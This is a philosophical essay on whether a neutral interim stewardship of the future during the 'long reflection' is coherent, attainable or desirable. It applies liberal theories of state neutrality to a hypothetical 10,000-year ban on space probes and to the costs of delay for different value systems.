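# Whether Neutral Interim Stewardship of the Future Is a Coherent Ideal

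## The long reflection and its promise to keep the question open

The long reflection is a proposed future period in which people would work out what is valuable. It would come after the danger of extinction has passed and before anyone makes a permanent choice about the far future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, promoted the idea from the late 2010s. Much of the discussion since has taken place among longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future. They point out that humanity, if it survives, may last for billions of years and settle other star systems, and that some early decisions about how to do so may be irreversible. They think nobody yet knows which decisions would be right, so humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding.

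During the long reflection, somebody must hold the resources, set the procedures and decide when to stop. The proposal appeals partly because its supporters present these arrangements as favouring no value system. A value system here is any view about what makes the future good or right, including views about justice and about how many people there should be. It is easy to confuse three questions about such neutral stewardship: whether it is coherent, meaning that some set of rules could in principle fit the description, whether real people and institutions could achieve it, and whether it would be desirable if they did.

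### Ord's three stages

In a 2019 conference talk in London, Ord set out what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. Its three stages are existential security, the long reflection, and the fulfilment of humanity's potential.

Existential security is the condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Ord uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is any event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. He puts the risk from natural causes at no more than about one in 10,000 per century, and the risk from emerging technologies, chiefly engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, at roughly one in six over the coming century. Asked how low the risk would have to fall, Ord answered that a steady one in a million per century would give humanity about a million centuries on average before a catastrophe, and that a risk that kept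 declining would be better still. A declining risk is better because any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually, while a risk that shrinks fast enough leaves a real chance that catastrophe never comes.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explains the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia such as a world under permanent totalitarian rule. Lock-in is the general term for a state in which people can no longer change some values or institutions, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. It can happen without catastrophe or malice if a well-meaning generation commits the whole future to its own best theory, and the long reflection is a safeguard against this too. But existential security also involves some permanence, since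 Ord wants norms and institutions that keep risk low forever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and the economist Robin Hanson press this point, objecting that reaching safety may itself require some of the decisions that the reflection was meant to postpone.

Once safe, humanity could turn to the questions it had put off. Ord gave examples in an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. How should people govern a growing number of planets? If they can alter their bodies, should all humans keep certain qualities in common or diverge over millions of years? Should there be one unified future or a liberal diversity of futures, and would the diverse ones need a constitution to stop them from destroying each other? Ord pictures a public conversation that anyone could join, while others got on with their own projects. Moral philosophers would be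 central, but he also wants scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists to say which futures are feasible.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the idea, reproduces the passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord says that the reflection should produce a final answer to which future is best. Ideally this would be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, it would be the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence proves impossible, Ord would look for the future that best accommodates the remaining views, and in a note he considers dividing the galaxies between them. Fulfilment, the last stage, means carrying out whatever the reflection recommends. Ord says almost nothing about what this would involve, which is consistent with his view that it is still unknown.

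### How long it would last

Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. Ord told Fitch that it could last for centuries, and in the note in his book he wrote "centuries (or more)". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years before humanity decides whether to attempt to spread to the stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects this and other early statements. In January 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, in 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. By September of that year he was speaking of perhaps a million years, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA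 Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also quotes the writer Wei Dai's "thousands or millions of years".

These are guesses. MacAskill defends his by arguing that little would be lost by delay, since Earth will stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years and the stars will burn for a hundred trillion. He offers no estimate of how fast moral inquiry moves. The main physical loss from waiting comes from the expansion of the universe, which carries galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord puts this loss at about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, humanity would lose two millionths of what it could ever reach during 10,000 years of reflection, and about one part in five thousand during a million years. People alive at the start might prefer to measure the delay in lifetimes rather than by the share of galaxies lost.

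### Where the claim of neutrality enters

MacAskill's case for waiting begins with past moral errors. Aristotle was clever, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet he thought slavery was justified. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling, and that they should therefore invest in learning more about morality and avoid closing off alternatives in the meantime.

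MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was looking for a goal that people with all sorts of value systems could accept. He wanted one because people differ deeply about what civilisation is for, and a shared goal would let them coordinate now without first settling who is right. His candidate is the long reflection, which he said should lock in as little as possible and not commit to one particular moral methodology. It should commit only to things that seem extremely good on basically any moral view that might turn out to be correct, and on any correct account of how people come to know moral truths. His examples were higher intelligence (all else equal), better empirical understanding, a greater ability to empathise, more time and more cooperation.

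MacAskill implicitly claims neutrality in this passage, though he does not use the word "neutral". His test for commitments in the interim period is that they must be good according to every moral view that might be correct, or nearly every one, since "basically" leaves room for a few exceptions. If the arrangements passed, people could agree to them without first settling which moral view is correct. He also thinks many different people could support this one vision. That is a separate claim, because a rule might pass the test and still attract few supporters, or attract a broad coalition while leaving some group worse off.

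MacAskill applies the same caution to artificial intelligence. He is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, yet he told the Future of Life Institute that it would be reckless to instruct very capable AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new experiences relevant to moral questions, while humans kept the judgement or handed it over very gradually. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that developers might give AI systems a goal in which power is widely spread and people can reflect, "not committing to some narrow view of the good".

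In 2018 he thought it very unlikely that events would unfold in such an orderly way, and he has never called it likely. International cooperation on that scale is rare, though he cited the eradication of smallpox as a case where it worked.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill has since placed the long reflection in a wider category. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he now works, he defines viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place") as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia would look like, and there could be others without a single long period of debate.

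MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two rival approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad, because each generation's utopias have looked dreadful to later ones. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, with no picture of the destination. MacAskill takes their name from the futurist Kevin Kelly, and Karl Popper had earlier called the approach piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees much in favour of it but thinks it inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would then come at once, and people would have to make choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. A viatopian would choose whatever leaves society best able to steer. MacAskill compares this to the situation of travellers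 lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but still know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

The promise of openness carries over from the earlier proposal, but it now rests largely on an analogy with what the political philosopher John Rawls called "primary goods," things a rational person wants whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have such goods too.

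### What the interim rules must settle

An interim rule is any rule in force during the reflection that governs how people hold resources, how they run the deliberation, or when the period ends. Neither Ord nor MacAskill offers a full set. MacAskill said in both of his 2018 interviews that the structure needed far more work, but his and Ord's remarks show what the rules would have to cover.

MacAskill floated the idea of dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each by his estimate, and letting them trade. He expected a fairly good outcome, but thought it uncertain whether anyone could enforce the division into the far future. He also noted that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might fail to find it.

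Somebody has to decide who takes part in the long reflection, what counts as a good argument and how much to trust machines. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, which most people alive at the time had no part in. *Reading List Preview* draws a concern from this comparison. If reflectiveness is the main test of which values deserve a hearing, reflective people may conclude that those who disagree with them have not thought enough, and may stop taking their values seriously.

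People must agree that they have a final answer before they can act on it, and the same blogger asks how anyone could know that the reflection was complete. MacAskill doubts that people will ever be certain. He expects them to finish with some confidence in each of several moral views, and suggests that they might then divide resources in proportion to that confidence. A rule for ending the reflection would therefore have to specify how much doubt is acceptable and who decides when it is over.

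### Six value systems as test cases

To judge whether such rules favour anyone, we need to know who might object to them. The six value systems below are simplified types, and a real person may combine several. Interim rules distribute resources, time and inquiry, and people who hold these value systems disagree about whether more of each is worth having at all.

- On the expansionist view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people turn into good lives, so that twice as many galaxies full of flourishing people are twice as good. One route to it is the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being and so treats the addition of happy people as an improvement. MacAskill thinks that philosophers underrate the arguments for the total view.
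- Those who hold the suffering-focused view give priority to preventing suffering. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, uses the term "downside-focused" for value systems that in practice recommend mainly making bad outcomes less likely. Gloor doubts that the prospect of careful reflection later on offers such people much, because most of the suffering they fear lies in futures where careful people never gain control.
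- The present-people view is about those who already exist. MacAskill describes a close relative of it, on which only people who will exist in any case matter, and creating extra happy people is no gain. He argues that someone unsure between this and the total view should still concentrate on the far future, because the total view puts so much more at stake there.
- Preservationists want people to leave nature and the cosmos alone. After Ord's talk the interviewer raised an extreme version, on which humanity should die out and let the plants and animals have the earth; Ord replied that his book had a little to say to such people, depending on what had brought them to the view. Milder preservationists would keep humanity but confine it to Earth. Ord told Fitch that humans might one day save Earth's biosphere from the brightening sun by carrying it to planets around other stars, and a preservationist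 about the cosmos could regard that rescue as vandalism.
- According to the settled-doctrine view, the answer is already known. Its holder may be a religious believer who relies on revelation or a secular moralist with no doubts. MacAskill accepted, when his interviewer pressed him, that most people in the world would at least call themselves theological moral realists, that is, believers in moral truths with a religious basis. Many of them may think that there is more to learn. For those who do not, 10,000 years of inquiry has nothing to discover.
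- Someone with the easily satisfied view gets nearly all they want from a small share of resources. A person who hopes for one lasting civilisation, rich in art and friendship, might need a single planet. Under MacAskill's equal division this person would have far more than enough with a thousand galaxies, while an expansionist with the same holding would control one ten-billionth of what they would like to see put to use.

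Liberal political philosophers have long worked on a smaller version of this problem. They ask how a state's institutions can be fair to all its citizens when its rules bind people who disagree about religion and what makes a good life. Some answer that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, though they differ over whether neutrality should apply to the aims of its laws, their effects or the reasons behind them. Rawls's primary goods, which MacAskill borrows for viatopia, come from this tradition. Interim rules would have to cope with wider disagreement, because the people under them would disagree not only about how to live, as Rawls's citizens do, but also about justice, population and what, if anything, to do with the rest of the universe.

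## What it means for a rule to be neutral

Liberal arguments for a neutral state grew out of arguments for religious toleration. People cared passionately about religion and could not settle it to everyone's satisfaction, so liberals concluded that the state should stop imposing an answer. Rudisill explains in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill* that modern liberals extend this reasoning to conceptions of the good in general, meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living. But liberals disagree about what neutrality requires. The philosopher Gerald Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of his colleagues seem to know whether they are for or against it, despite "considerable confusion" about what it is.

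In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls drew the distinctions that much of the later debate relies on, and he restated them in Lecture V of *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked in which senses his own theory, justice as fairness, was neutral. That theory guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and, roughly, allows economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. Rawls hoped citizens could accept it whatever their "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a whole religious or philosophical outlook. He was uneasy about the word "neutrality" because some of its associations are misleading and others suggest principles that no state could follow.

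### A ban on space probes

Suppose that at the start of the long reflection a world council bans the launch of self-replicating space probes for 10,000 years. A self-replicating probe would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or moon there, and build copies of itself, which would fly on and do the same. One launch could begin the settlement of the galaxy, and the people who sent the first probe might be unable to recall its descendants. The council says it wants to stop anyone from making this choice for the whole future before humanity has thought it over. The ban applies to everyone. When it expires, the council's successors may permit launches or forbid them for good.

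Whether this interim ban is neutral depends on which sense of the word we use. Its wording mentions no value system, but it makes expansionists, who want as many galaxies as possible filled with good lives, wait 10,000 years, while preservationists get the untouched cosmos they want for at least that long.

### Neutral procedures

In the strictest sense, a procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to any moral value. Rawls suspects this is impossible, since anyone who calls a procedure justified seems to appeal to some value. He therefore allows a weaker version, in which the justification may appeal to values such as impartiality, consistency across cases, and an equal chance for all parties to present their claims. A judge in a boundary dispute can rely on these without having an opinion about what the neighbours should do with their land.

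Rawls says that justice as fairness is not procedurally neutral, even in the weaker version. Its principles set out what people owe each other, and it rests on a picture of citizens as free and equal people who cooperate on fair terms. Rudisill nevertheless describes the theory as procedurally neutral, because Rawls builds it from ideas present in the public culture of democracies and hopes it will attract an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different underlying reasons. Rawls's classification is better, because people can share values that go well beyond impartiality. If both neighbours in the boundary dispute believed that land should go to whoever needs it most, the judge could appeal to that shared belief, but the ruling would still rest on a substantive view about property.

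Relying on common ground also excludes people who do not share it. Rudisill's example is the "Calvinistic theory" that John Stuart Mill attacked in *On Liberty*, which holds that human nature is corrupt and that the only good people are capable of is obeying God. Rudisill adds the assumption that everyone must obey, not just believers. A Calvinist of this kind does not think disagreement about the good is reasonable, and sees no point in designing a state that heathens could accept. Rawls treats rationality as a value that citizens share, but this Calvinist may regard it as a primary source of evil. Rudisill says that Rawls knows about such people and does not see them as a problem for his theory. They are a bigger problem for the long reflection, which is supposed to accommodate people with the settled-doctrine view.

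Whether the probe ban is procedurally neutral depends on how the council adopted it, not on its text. A ban that follows a worldwide vote and open hearings is closer to neutral than an identical ban that the owners of the launch sites impose by themselves, because everyone had a chance to present a claim. But somebody had to decide who could vote. If the electorate was all living adults, a person with the suffering-focused view may object that the animals and future people who might suffer because of the probes had no say. Impartiality requires officials to treat all claimants alike, but it does not determine who the claimants are. So even the ban that follows a vote fails the strict version of the test, and it passes the weaker one only among people who already agree about whose claims count.

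### Three readings of neutral aims

Rawls also considers whether neutrality might be a matter of what institutions and policies aim at, and he lists three things this could mean.

On the first reading, the state must ensure that all citizens have an equal opportunity to advance any conception of the good they freely affirm. Rawls rejects this as it stands, because a just state cannot give slaveholders an opportunity to advance theirs, so he limits it to permissible conceptions, those that respect the principles of justice. He says that whether justice as fairness satisfies the amended version depends on what "equal opportunity" means.

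Both difficulties also arise with the probe ban. Expansionists under the ban may publish, campaign, raise money and design better probes, so they have as much opportunity as anyone if opportunity means the chance to persuade others. They have less if it means the chance to act on one's values, because the ban forbids the act they care about most, while preservationists need only leave the stars alone. The council could borrow Rawls's amendment and declare early launches impermissible because they take something that belongs to everyone. But that presupposes a theory about who owns the galaxies, which is one of the questions the reflection is meant to answer.

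On the second reading, the state must do nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another, or to give more help to the people who pursue it. Rawls accepts this reading, which is what "neutrality of aim" usually means. He thinks justice as fairness satisfies it, even though the theory will sometimes benefit one doctrine in practice. His example is the education of children in religious sects that want to live apart from the modern world. Rawls would require these children to learn about their constitutional rights, including the fact that leaving the faith is not a crime, so that they do not stay out of ignorance or fear. He admits that some may adopt a wider liberal outlook as a result. The state does not intend this effect, and Rawls thinks people may have to accept it, often with regret.

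A council's intent is harder to determine. Suppose sixty of its hundred members vote for the probe ban. Thirty-five want to keep the question open, and twenty-five are preservationists who hope that after 10,000 years nobody will want to leave Earth. The ban would have failed without the preservationists' votes, yet most of its supporters had no wish to favour anyone. The council's treatment of irreversible choices on the other side would be one kind of evidence. If it also forbids anyone to sign a permanent treaty that puts the stars off limits, its concern for keeping options open looks genuine. If it bans the probes but allows the treaty, expansionists have good reason to suspect it of favouring preservationists.

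Widespread agreement does not make an aim neutral. In *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), Steven Wall considers the proposal that a state may promote a good whenever there is a social consensus for doing so. He objects that a state could then promote a particular religion with firm popular support, and such a state does not look neutral. The same objection applies to MacAskill's hope that people with very different values could all support the long reflection. If nearly everyone were an expansionist, nearly everyone might approve of a council's rules to speed up expansion, but the few preservationists could still say correctly that the rules took sides.

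On the third and most demanding reading, the state must do nothing that makes people more likely to accept one conception of the good than another, unless it takes steps to cancel or compensate for the effect. Rawls rejects this reading and says neutrality of aim should not be confused with neutrality of effect or influence.

### Why Rawls calls neutrality of effect impracticable

Rawls thinks the main institutions of a just society inevitably influence which doctrines last and gain followers. People grow up under these institutions and form their beliefs and loyalties within them. He thinks trying to counteract this influence is futile, as is even trying to find out, for political purposes, how deep it goes. He takes all this to be common-sense political sociology.

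A doctrine can fail in a just society either because it conflicts directly with justice, as one that calls for the degradation of a racial group does, or because it is permissible but fails to attract followers. Rawls imagines a religion that can survive only if it controls the government and suppresses its rivals, and he expects that it would disappear from a society with secure liberties. Like the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that there is "no social world without loss", because no society has room for every way of life. Some that disappear may have been valuable. Rawls concedes that a political system under which they disappear is perhaps not neutral, given the connotations of the word, but he thinks it matters more whether the system is unjust to the people who hold the losing views.

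Like him, most defenders of state neutrality set neutrality of effect aside. Wall reports this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, and cites his own 2001 argument that they do so too quickly.

The probe ban is not neutral on the third reading. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, all of whom would grow up in a civilisation that forbids people to send probes to the stars. This might make them lose interest in space or long for it. To compensate for this influence, the council would have to know how many expansionists there would have been without the ban, and it has no way to find out.

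Rawls is concerned here with how many followers a doctrine has. For the long reflection, it also matters how well the future is likely to go by each value system's standards, which its popularity does not settle. The probe ban is unequal in this respect too, at least compared with a world in which anyone may launch at will. On Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach, expansionists who wait 10,000 years lose only about two millionths of what they could have had. But this assumes that the ban ends on time. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it becomes permanent, their expected loss is about 1 per cent, or 5,000 times as much. Preservationists gain from that same chance. People with the easily satisfied view, who need perhaps one planet, are barely affected. These comparisons depend on the baseline, and expansionists might prefer the ban to a race that their enemies would win.

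### Neutral justifications

In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore applies neutrality to the reasons for a political decision. A decision is neutral only if the state can justify it without assuming that one conception of the good life is intrinsically superior to others. He calls this neutrality of procedure, as opposed to outcome, and uses the term differently from Rawls. Larmore bases the requirement on respect for persons. Because people can think and act on reasons, those who impose a principle on others by force should be able to justify it to them as well as to themselves. He thinks people who disagree should argue from beliefs they still share.

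Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, reaches a similar position by separating two ideas that he finds in Joseph Raz's work. Consequential neutrality requires a government to help or hinder different ways of life equally. Justificatory neutrality allows a government's actions to help some ways of life more than others, but forbids the government to justify those actions by claiming that some ways of life are better. Kymlicka argues that Rawls must have meant the second, because the basic liberties have unequal consequences. When people are free to speak and associate, they leave some ways of life for others. A fixed fair share of income also goes further for people with cheap plans than for people with expensive ones. To equalise the results, a government would have to interfere with people's free choices or give more money to those who chose expensive lives.

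A rule can have a neutral justification without a neutral aim, because its supporters' motives may play no part in the best case for it. Suppose a town council closes a street to traffic on Sunday mornings to please the congregation of the church there. The aim is partisan, but the street is narrow and children play in it, so the closure also has a good safety justification that takes no side on religion. Conversely, a council with no wish to favour anyone might ban probes on the ground that wilderness is the natural state of the universe and needs no defence. Its members may sincerely believe they are being impartial, but their justification relies on a premise that preservationists believe and expansionists deny.

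Some liberals prefer to test a policy's justification rather than the motives behind it, because anyone can examine the public argument for a decision. Officials' aims are not always visible, as Wall points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a single decision may have several. But he also describes a difficulty raised by Alan Patten and Matthew Kramer. Suppose that a state promotes one religion because this is an effective way to keep the peace. Peace is a neutral end, so the policy may have an adequate neutral justification, yet the state is still taking sides. Similarly, during the long reflection, a council might pay for preservationist teaching in schools because children who love wild places are less likely to grow up and launch a probe illegally. The council would be promoting a value system in order to secure compliance. Defenders of neutrality can respond by adding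 a second condition, which forbids the state to pursue neutral ends by aiming to promote some permissible conceptions over others. Tahzib (2019), in his Oxford doctoral thesis, goes further and argues that neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions.

We can also ask whether the justification for a neutral rule is itself neutral. In *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Gaus discusses Larmore's reading of Mill and distinguishes a first level of neutrality, in the principles, from a second, in their justification. Mill's principles about when the law may interfere with people are neutral between ways of life. But he defends them by appealing to the value of individuality, which many people dispute, so on Larmore's reading they lack neutrality at the second level. Interim rules could have the same weakness. A council might adopt rules that treat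 every value system alike, but defend the arrangement by saying that a life of open-minded inquiry is best.

The obvious argument for the probe ban is that a launch is irreversible, people may later learn whether launching is a good idea, and little is lost by waiting. The argument does not rank any value system above another, so it passes Larmore's test. Even an expansionist can accept it. If waiting loses two millionths of the reachable resources, and value is proportional to resources, then the delay is worthwhile as long as it improves the eventual use of those resources by more than about two millionths. But this calculation leaves out the risk that the ban never ends, and it holds only if there is something to learn. People who are already certain of the answer expect no improvement, so for them any delay to the policy they think is right is a loss.

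The second premise is only that the matter is not yet settled, not that any doctrine is false. It therefore passes Larmore's test, which concerns claims about the good life. But many liberals want public justifications to avoid other controversial philosophical claims too, as Wall mentions in the notes to his article. A believer who thinks that revelation has settled the matter will regard the second premise as such a claim, so the argument for the ban is not neutral by this wider standard.

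### Nozick's prohibition

Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if a prohibition has an independent justification, the fact that it benefits some people much more than others is no reason to call it partial. He is answering the charge that a state which protects property favours the people who own it. He asks the reader to suppose that some men are potential rapists and that no women are. A law against rape would then benefit women more than men, but it would be absurd for potential rapists to complain that the law is biased between the sexes, because it is independently justified by people's right to control their own bodies and to be safe from violence.

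Nozick adds the condition, however, that people must have introduced the prohibition, or must be keeping it, for something like the reasons that justify it, and not for the sake of its unequal benefits. He asks, but does not answer, how we should regard a law that has a good independent justification but survives only because of whom it benefits. Such a law would pass Larmore's test, which requires only that a neutral justification exist, but would not obviously meet Nozick's condition.

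This matters for the probe ban because the ban lasts so long. The first council might adopt it out of caution, for reasons that expansionists accept. Three thousand years later, the council might have a preservationist majority that no longer considers those reasons and keeps the ban because it likes the result. The ban's wording and effects would not have changed, and the original justification might still be sound, but the ban would no longer meet Nozick's condition.

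The two prohibitions also differ in how secure their justifications are. Hardly anyone disputes that people have a right not to be attacked. The council's reasons for caution are much easier to dispute, so its members have to show that those reasons are good and cannot simply dismiss an expansionist's complaint the way Nozick dismisses the potential rapists' complaint.

### Incoherent, unattainable or undesirable

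A critic who says neutral stewardship "cannot work" may mean that the ideal is incoherent, unattainable or undesirable, and each claim needs different evidence.

An ideal is incoherent if its requirements cannot all be met even in principle. To prove this, a critic has to argue from the requirements themselves, so historical evidence about biased councils is irrelevant. The defender needs only one possible rule that meets every requirement, even if nobody would ever adopt it. A critic who says that no policy on probes could affect expansionists and preservationists equally must therefore rule out both the 10,000-year ban and the alternatives, such as slower launches, galaxies set aside as reserves, or compensation for the losers.

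Some critics of liberalism say that neutrality is incoherent because every definite political programme relies on values that somebody disputes. This objection would refute an ideal of neutrality about everything, but not Rawls's view, which asks the state to be neutral between comprehensive doctrines and openly relies on a view about justice. Supporters of the long reflection cannot so easily give this reply, because the value systems they want to be neutral between include views about justice.

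An ideal can also be incoherent because it combines conflicting senses of neutrality. Suppose the council must compensate for any influence it has on people's values, and must also never do anything intended to help one value system more than another. If the probe ban makes expansionism less popular, the council could compensate by funding expansionist books and lectures, but it would then be giving expansionists extra help on purpose. A defender might reply that restoring a group to its earlier position is not favouritism. This may well be right, but it makes the second requirement depend on a baseline that the original wording did not mention.

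An ideal is unattainable if its requirements cannot be met in practice. Evidence that an ideal is unattainable concerns what people and institutions can do, including how officials behave when nobody can remove them, how well anyone can measure influence on beliefs, and how long rules last. Rawls's objection to neutrality of effect is mainly of this kind, since he bases it on how institutions shape people. The probe ban can also be criticized as unattainable, because it would have to last about twice as long as writing has existed, and no government has come close to enforcing a rule for that long. Such evidence can go out of date, because future institutions may be better than ours. An unattainable ideal can still be useful, because stewards may be able to get closer to it. This is harder when the requirements contradict each other, because a council that moves closer to one may move further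 from another and would need to know which matters more.

An ideal is undesirable if meeting its requirements would be wrong. Showing that it would be wrong takes moral argument and judgements about cases. In Nozick's example, a state might be able to even out the effects of a law against rape by compensating potential rapists, but that is no reason to do so. Kymlicka's point about liberty also applies, since a government might manage to equalise the popularity of different ways of life by restricting whom people may listen to. A critic who calls an ideal undesirable has to rely on some value, and a defender may answer that not everyone shares it, but this answer has limits. Suppose one group wants to launch probes to build worlds full of captives. A council neutral towards all value systems would have to give this plan the same standing as any other until the reflection was over. The council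 could exclude the plan as impermissible, as Rawls would, but it would then be relying on a view about justice that the group rejects.

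## Whether an interim rule can affect all value systems equally

MacAskill's test for interim commitments is whether they are good on basically any moral view. The test concerns effects, so a council's good intentions are not enough to pass it. Neutrality of effect is stricter, because it also forbids a rule from improving one side's prospects more than another's. Rawls thought no state could be neutral in this way, but his reasons concerned how institutions influence belief, whereas the effects of a long delay are partly physical.

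### Equal effect defined

Take a value system v and an interim rule R. Let P(v, R) stand for v's prospects under R, meaning how well an informed person would expect the future to go, by v's own standards, with R in force. Let B be the baseline, the situation with which we compare R. The effect of R on v is then

P(v, R) − P(v, B)

and R has equal effect if this difference is the same for every value system on a stated list. The political philosopher Alan Patten, in a 2012 article also called *Liberal Neutrality*, gives a similar definition for states. On his version a policy is neutral in effect when, relative to "an appropriate baseline", we would not expect it to affect different conceptions of the good unequally. Both definitions concern expected effects, so a rule does not stop being neutral because one side later has bad luck.

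The difference need not be positive. A rule that made the future equally worse by everyone's standards would still affect everyone equally. A rule that helped everyone, but some more than others, would pass MacAskill's test but fail this one.

Applying the definition requires a list of the value systems that count. Each system adds a condition that the rule must meet, so a longer list makes equality harder to achieve. Patten would leave some conceptions of the good off a state's list. He bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by their own values, and he argues that someone who claims this opportunity while denying it to others contradicts himself. A council could use the same argument to exclude the group that wants to build worlds full of captives. But the council would then be relying on the value of self-determination, which some people with the settled-doctrine view reject.

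A common measure is also necessary, since value systems do not share a unit, but each way of setting the scale makes somebody's losses look small. One option is to score each system's prospects from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst possible future by its standards and 100 the best. Expansionists could object that this hides how much is at stake on their view, and might prefer to count lives. But if the council counts lives, a small change in the expansionists' prospects will outweigh anything that could happen to people who hope for one lasting civilisation. The 0 to 100 scale is also biased, because the worst future on the suffering-focused view might contain galaxies full of torment, and preventing a century of misery on one planet would then barely change the score.

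### What a delay costs, and whom

Suppose the rule delays all settlement beyond the solar system. What expansionists would lose depends on how much of the universe people could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates this from the standard model of cosmology, in which space expands at an accelerating rate. Even light leaving Earth today would never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year.

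A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so when the radius shrinks by a tiny fraction, the volume shrinks by about three times that fraction. Three divided by 16.5 billion is one part in 5.5 billion, which agrees with Ord's rounded figure of one part in five billion a year, or three or four galaxies a year. The losses for longer delays are as follows:

| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
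|---|---|---|
| 1 year | one part in 5 billion | 3 or 4 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002 per cent | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent | 3 to 4 million |
| 50 million years | 1 per cent | about 200 million |

According to Ord, the percentages hardly change if spacecraft travel at only a fiftieth of the speed of light. They depend on the universe's accelerating expansion, though, and he warns that the standard cosmological model is not settled. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, the limits he describes may not apply, and expansionists might lose even less from a delay.

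In *The precipice*, Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because he thinks the percentage of galaxies lost through delay matters more than the number. That percentage is tiny, and an equally small percentage improvement in the speed of spacecraft or the chance of success would make up for the loss.

As well as letting galaxies move out of reach, delay wastes the light of stars that burn while nobody uses it. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated this second loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed ten trillion stars, each able to support ten billion people, and concluded that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. If computers powered by those stars could run human minds, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

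Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to maximise the number of worthwhile lives should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, so a 10,000-year wait is worthwhile for expansionists if it reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Since the long reflection would begin when the risk of extinction was already low, most of the reduction would have to come from avoiding bad permanent choices, which Bostrom also counts as existential risks.

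Bostrom extends the conclusion to people who are not utilitarians, as long as a large part of what they value keeps growing with the number of lives and they do not discount the future much. The second condition matters over 10,000 years because a person who valued each year's benefits 1 per cent less than the previous year's would see almost no value in a settlement that began that late.

The present-people view gives a very different result. Bostrom considers a utilitarian version of it, which he calls "person-affecting". If nobody now alive could live to see the settlement of space, then in a sudden extinction they would lose an average of perhaps 40 more years each, a terrible loss but comparable to those from poverty and disease. Bostrom then supposes at least a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough that stops ageing, so that some living people might enjoy the benefits of settlement for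 a very long time. In that case, people who hold the view should want technology to advance quickly, but they must weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first.

For these people a delay of 10,000 years is 250 times as long as the 40 years they can expect to live. If the interim rule also holds back treatments for ageing, because longer lives would change humanity irreversibly, everyone alive at the start will die before the reflection ends. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should be condemned to act as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others could one day dance on the floor above. If the rule delays only the probes and allows the treatments, people may live long enough to see the end of the reflection, and their loss is much smaller. The expansionists' physical loss is about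 0.0002 per cent either way. The claim by supporters of the reflection that waiting loses almost nothing therefore applies to only one family of views.

### An argument that somebody must lose

The case of delay suggests a general argument against neutrality of effect.

1. Some value systems have better prospects if humanity waits, and others have better prospects if it acts.
2. Humanity must either wait or act.
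3. So whichever it does, some value systems will have better prospects, and others worse, than if it had done the opposite.
4. This is an unequal effect unless the losers receive compensation that makes up the difference.
5. So without compensation, no rule about waiting is neutral in effect.

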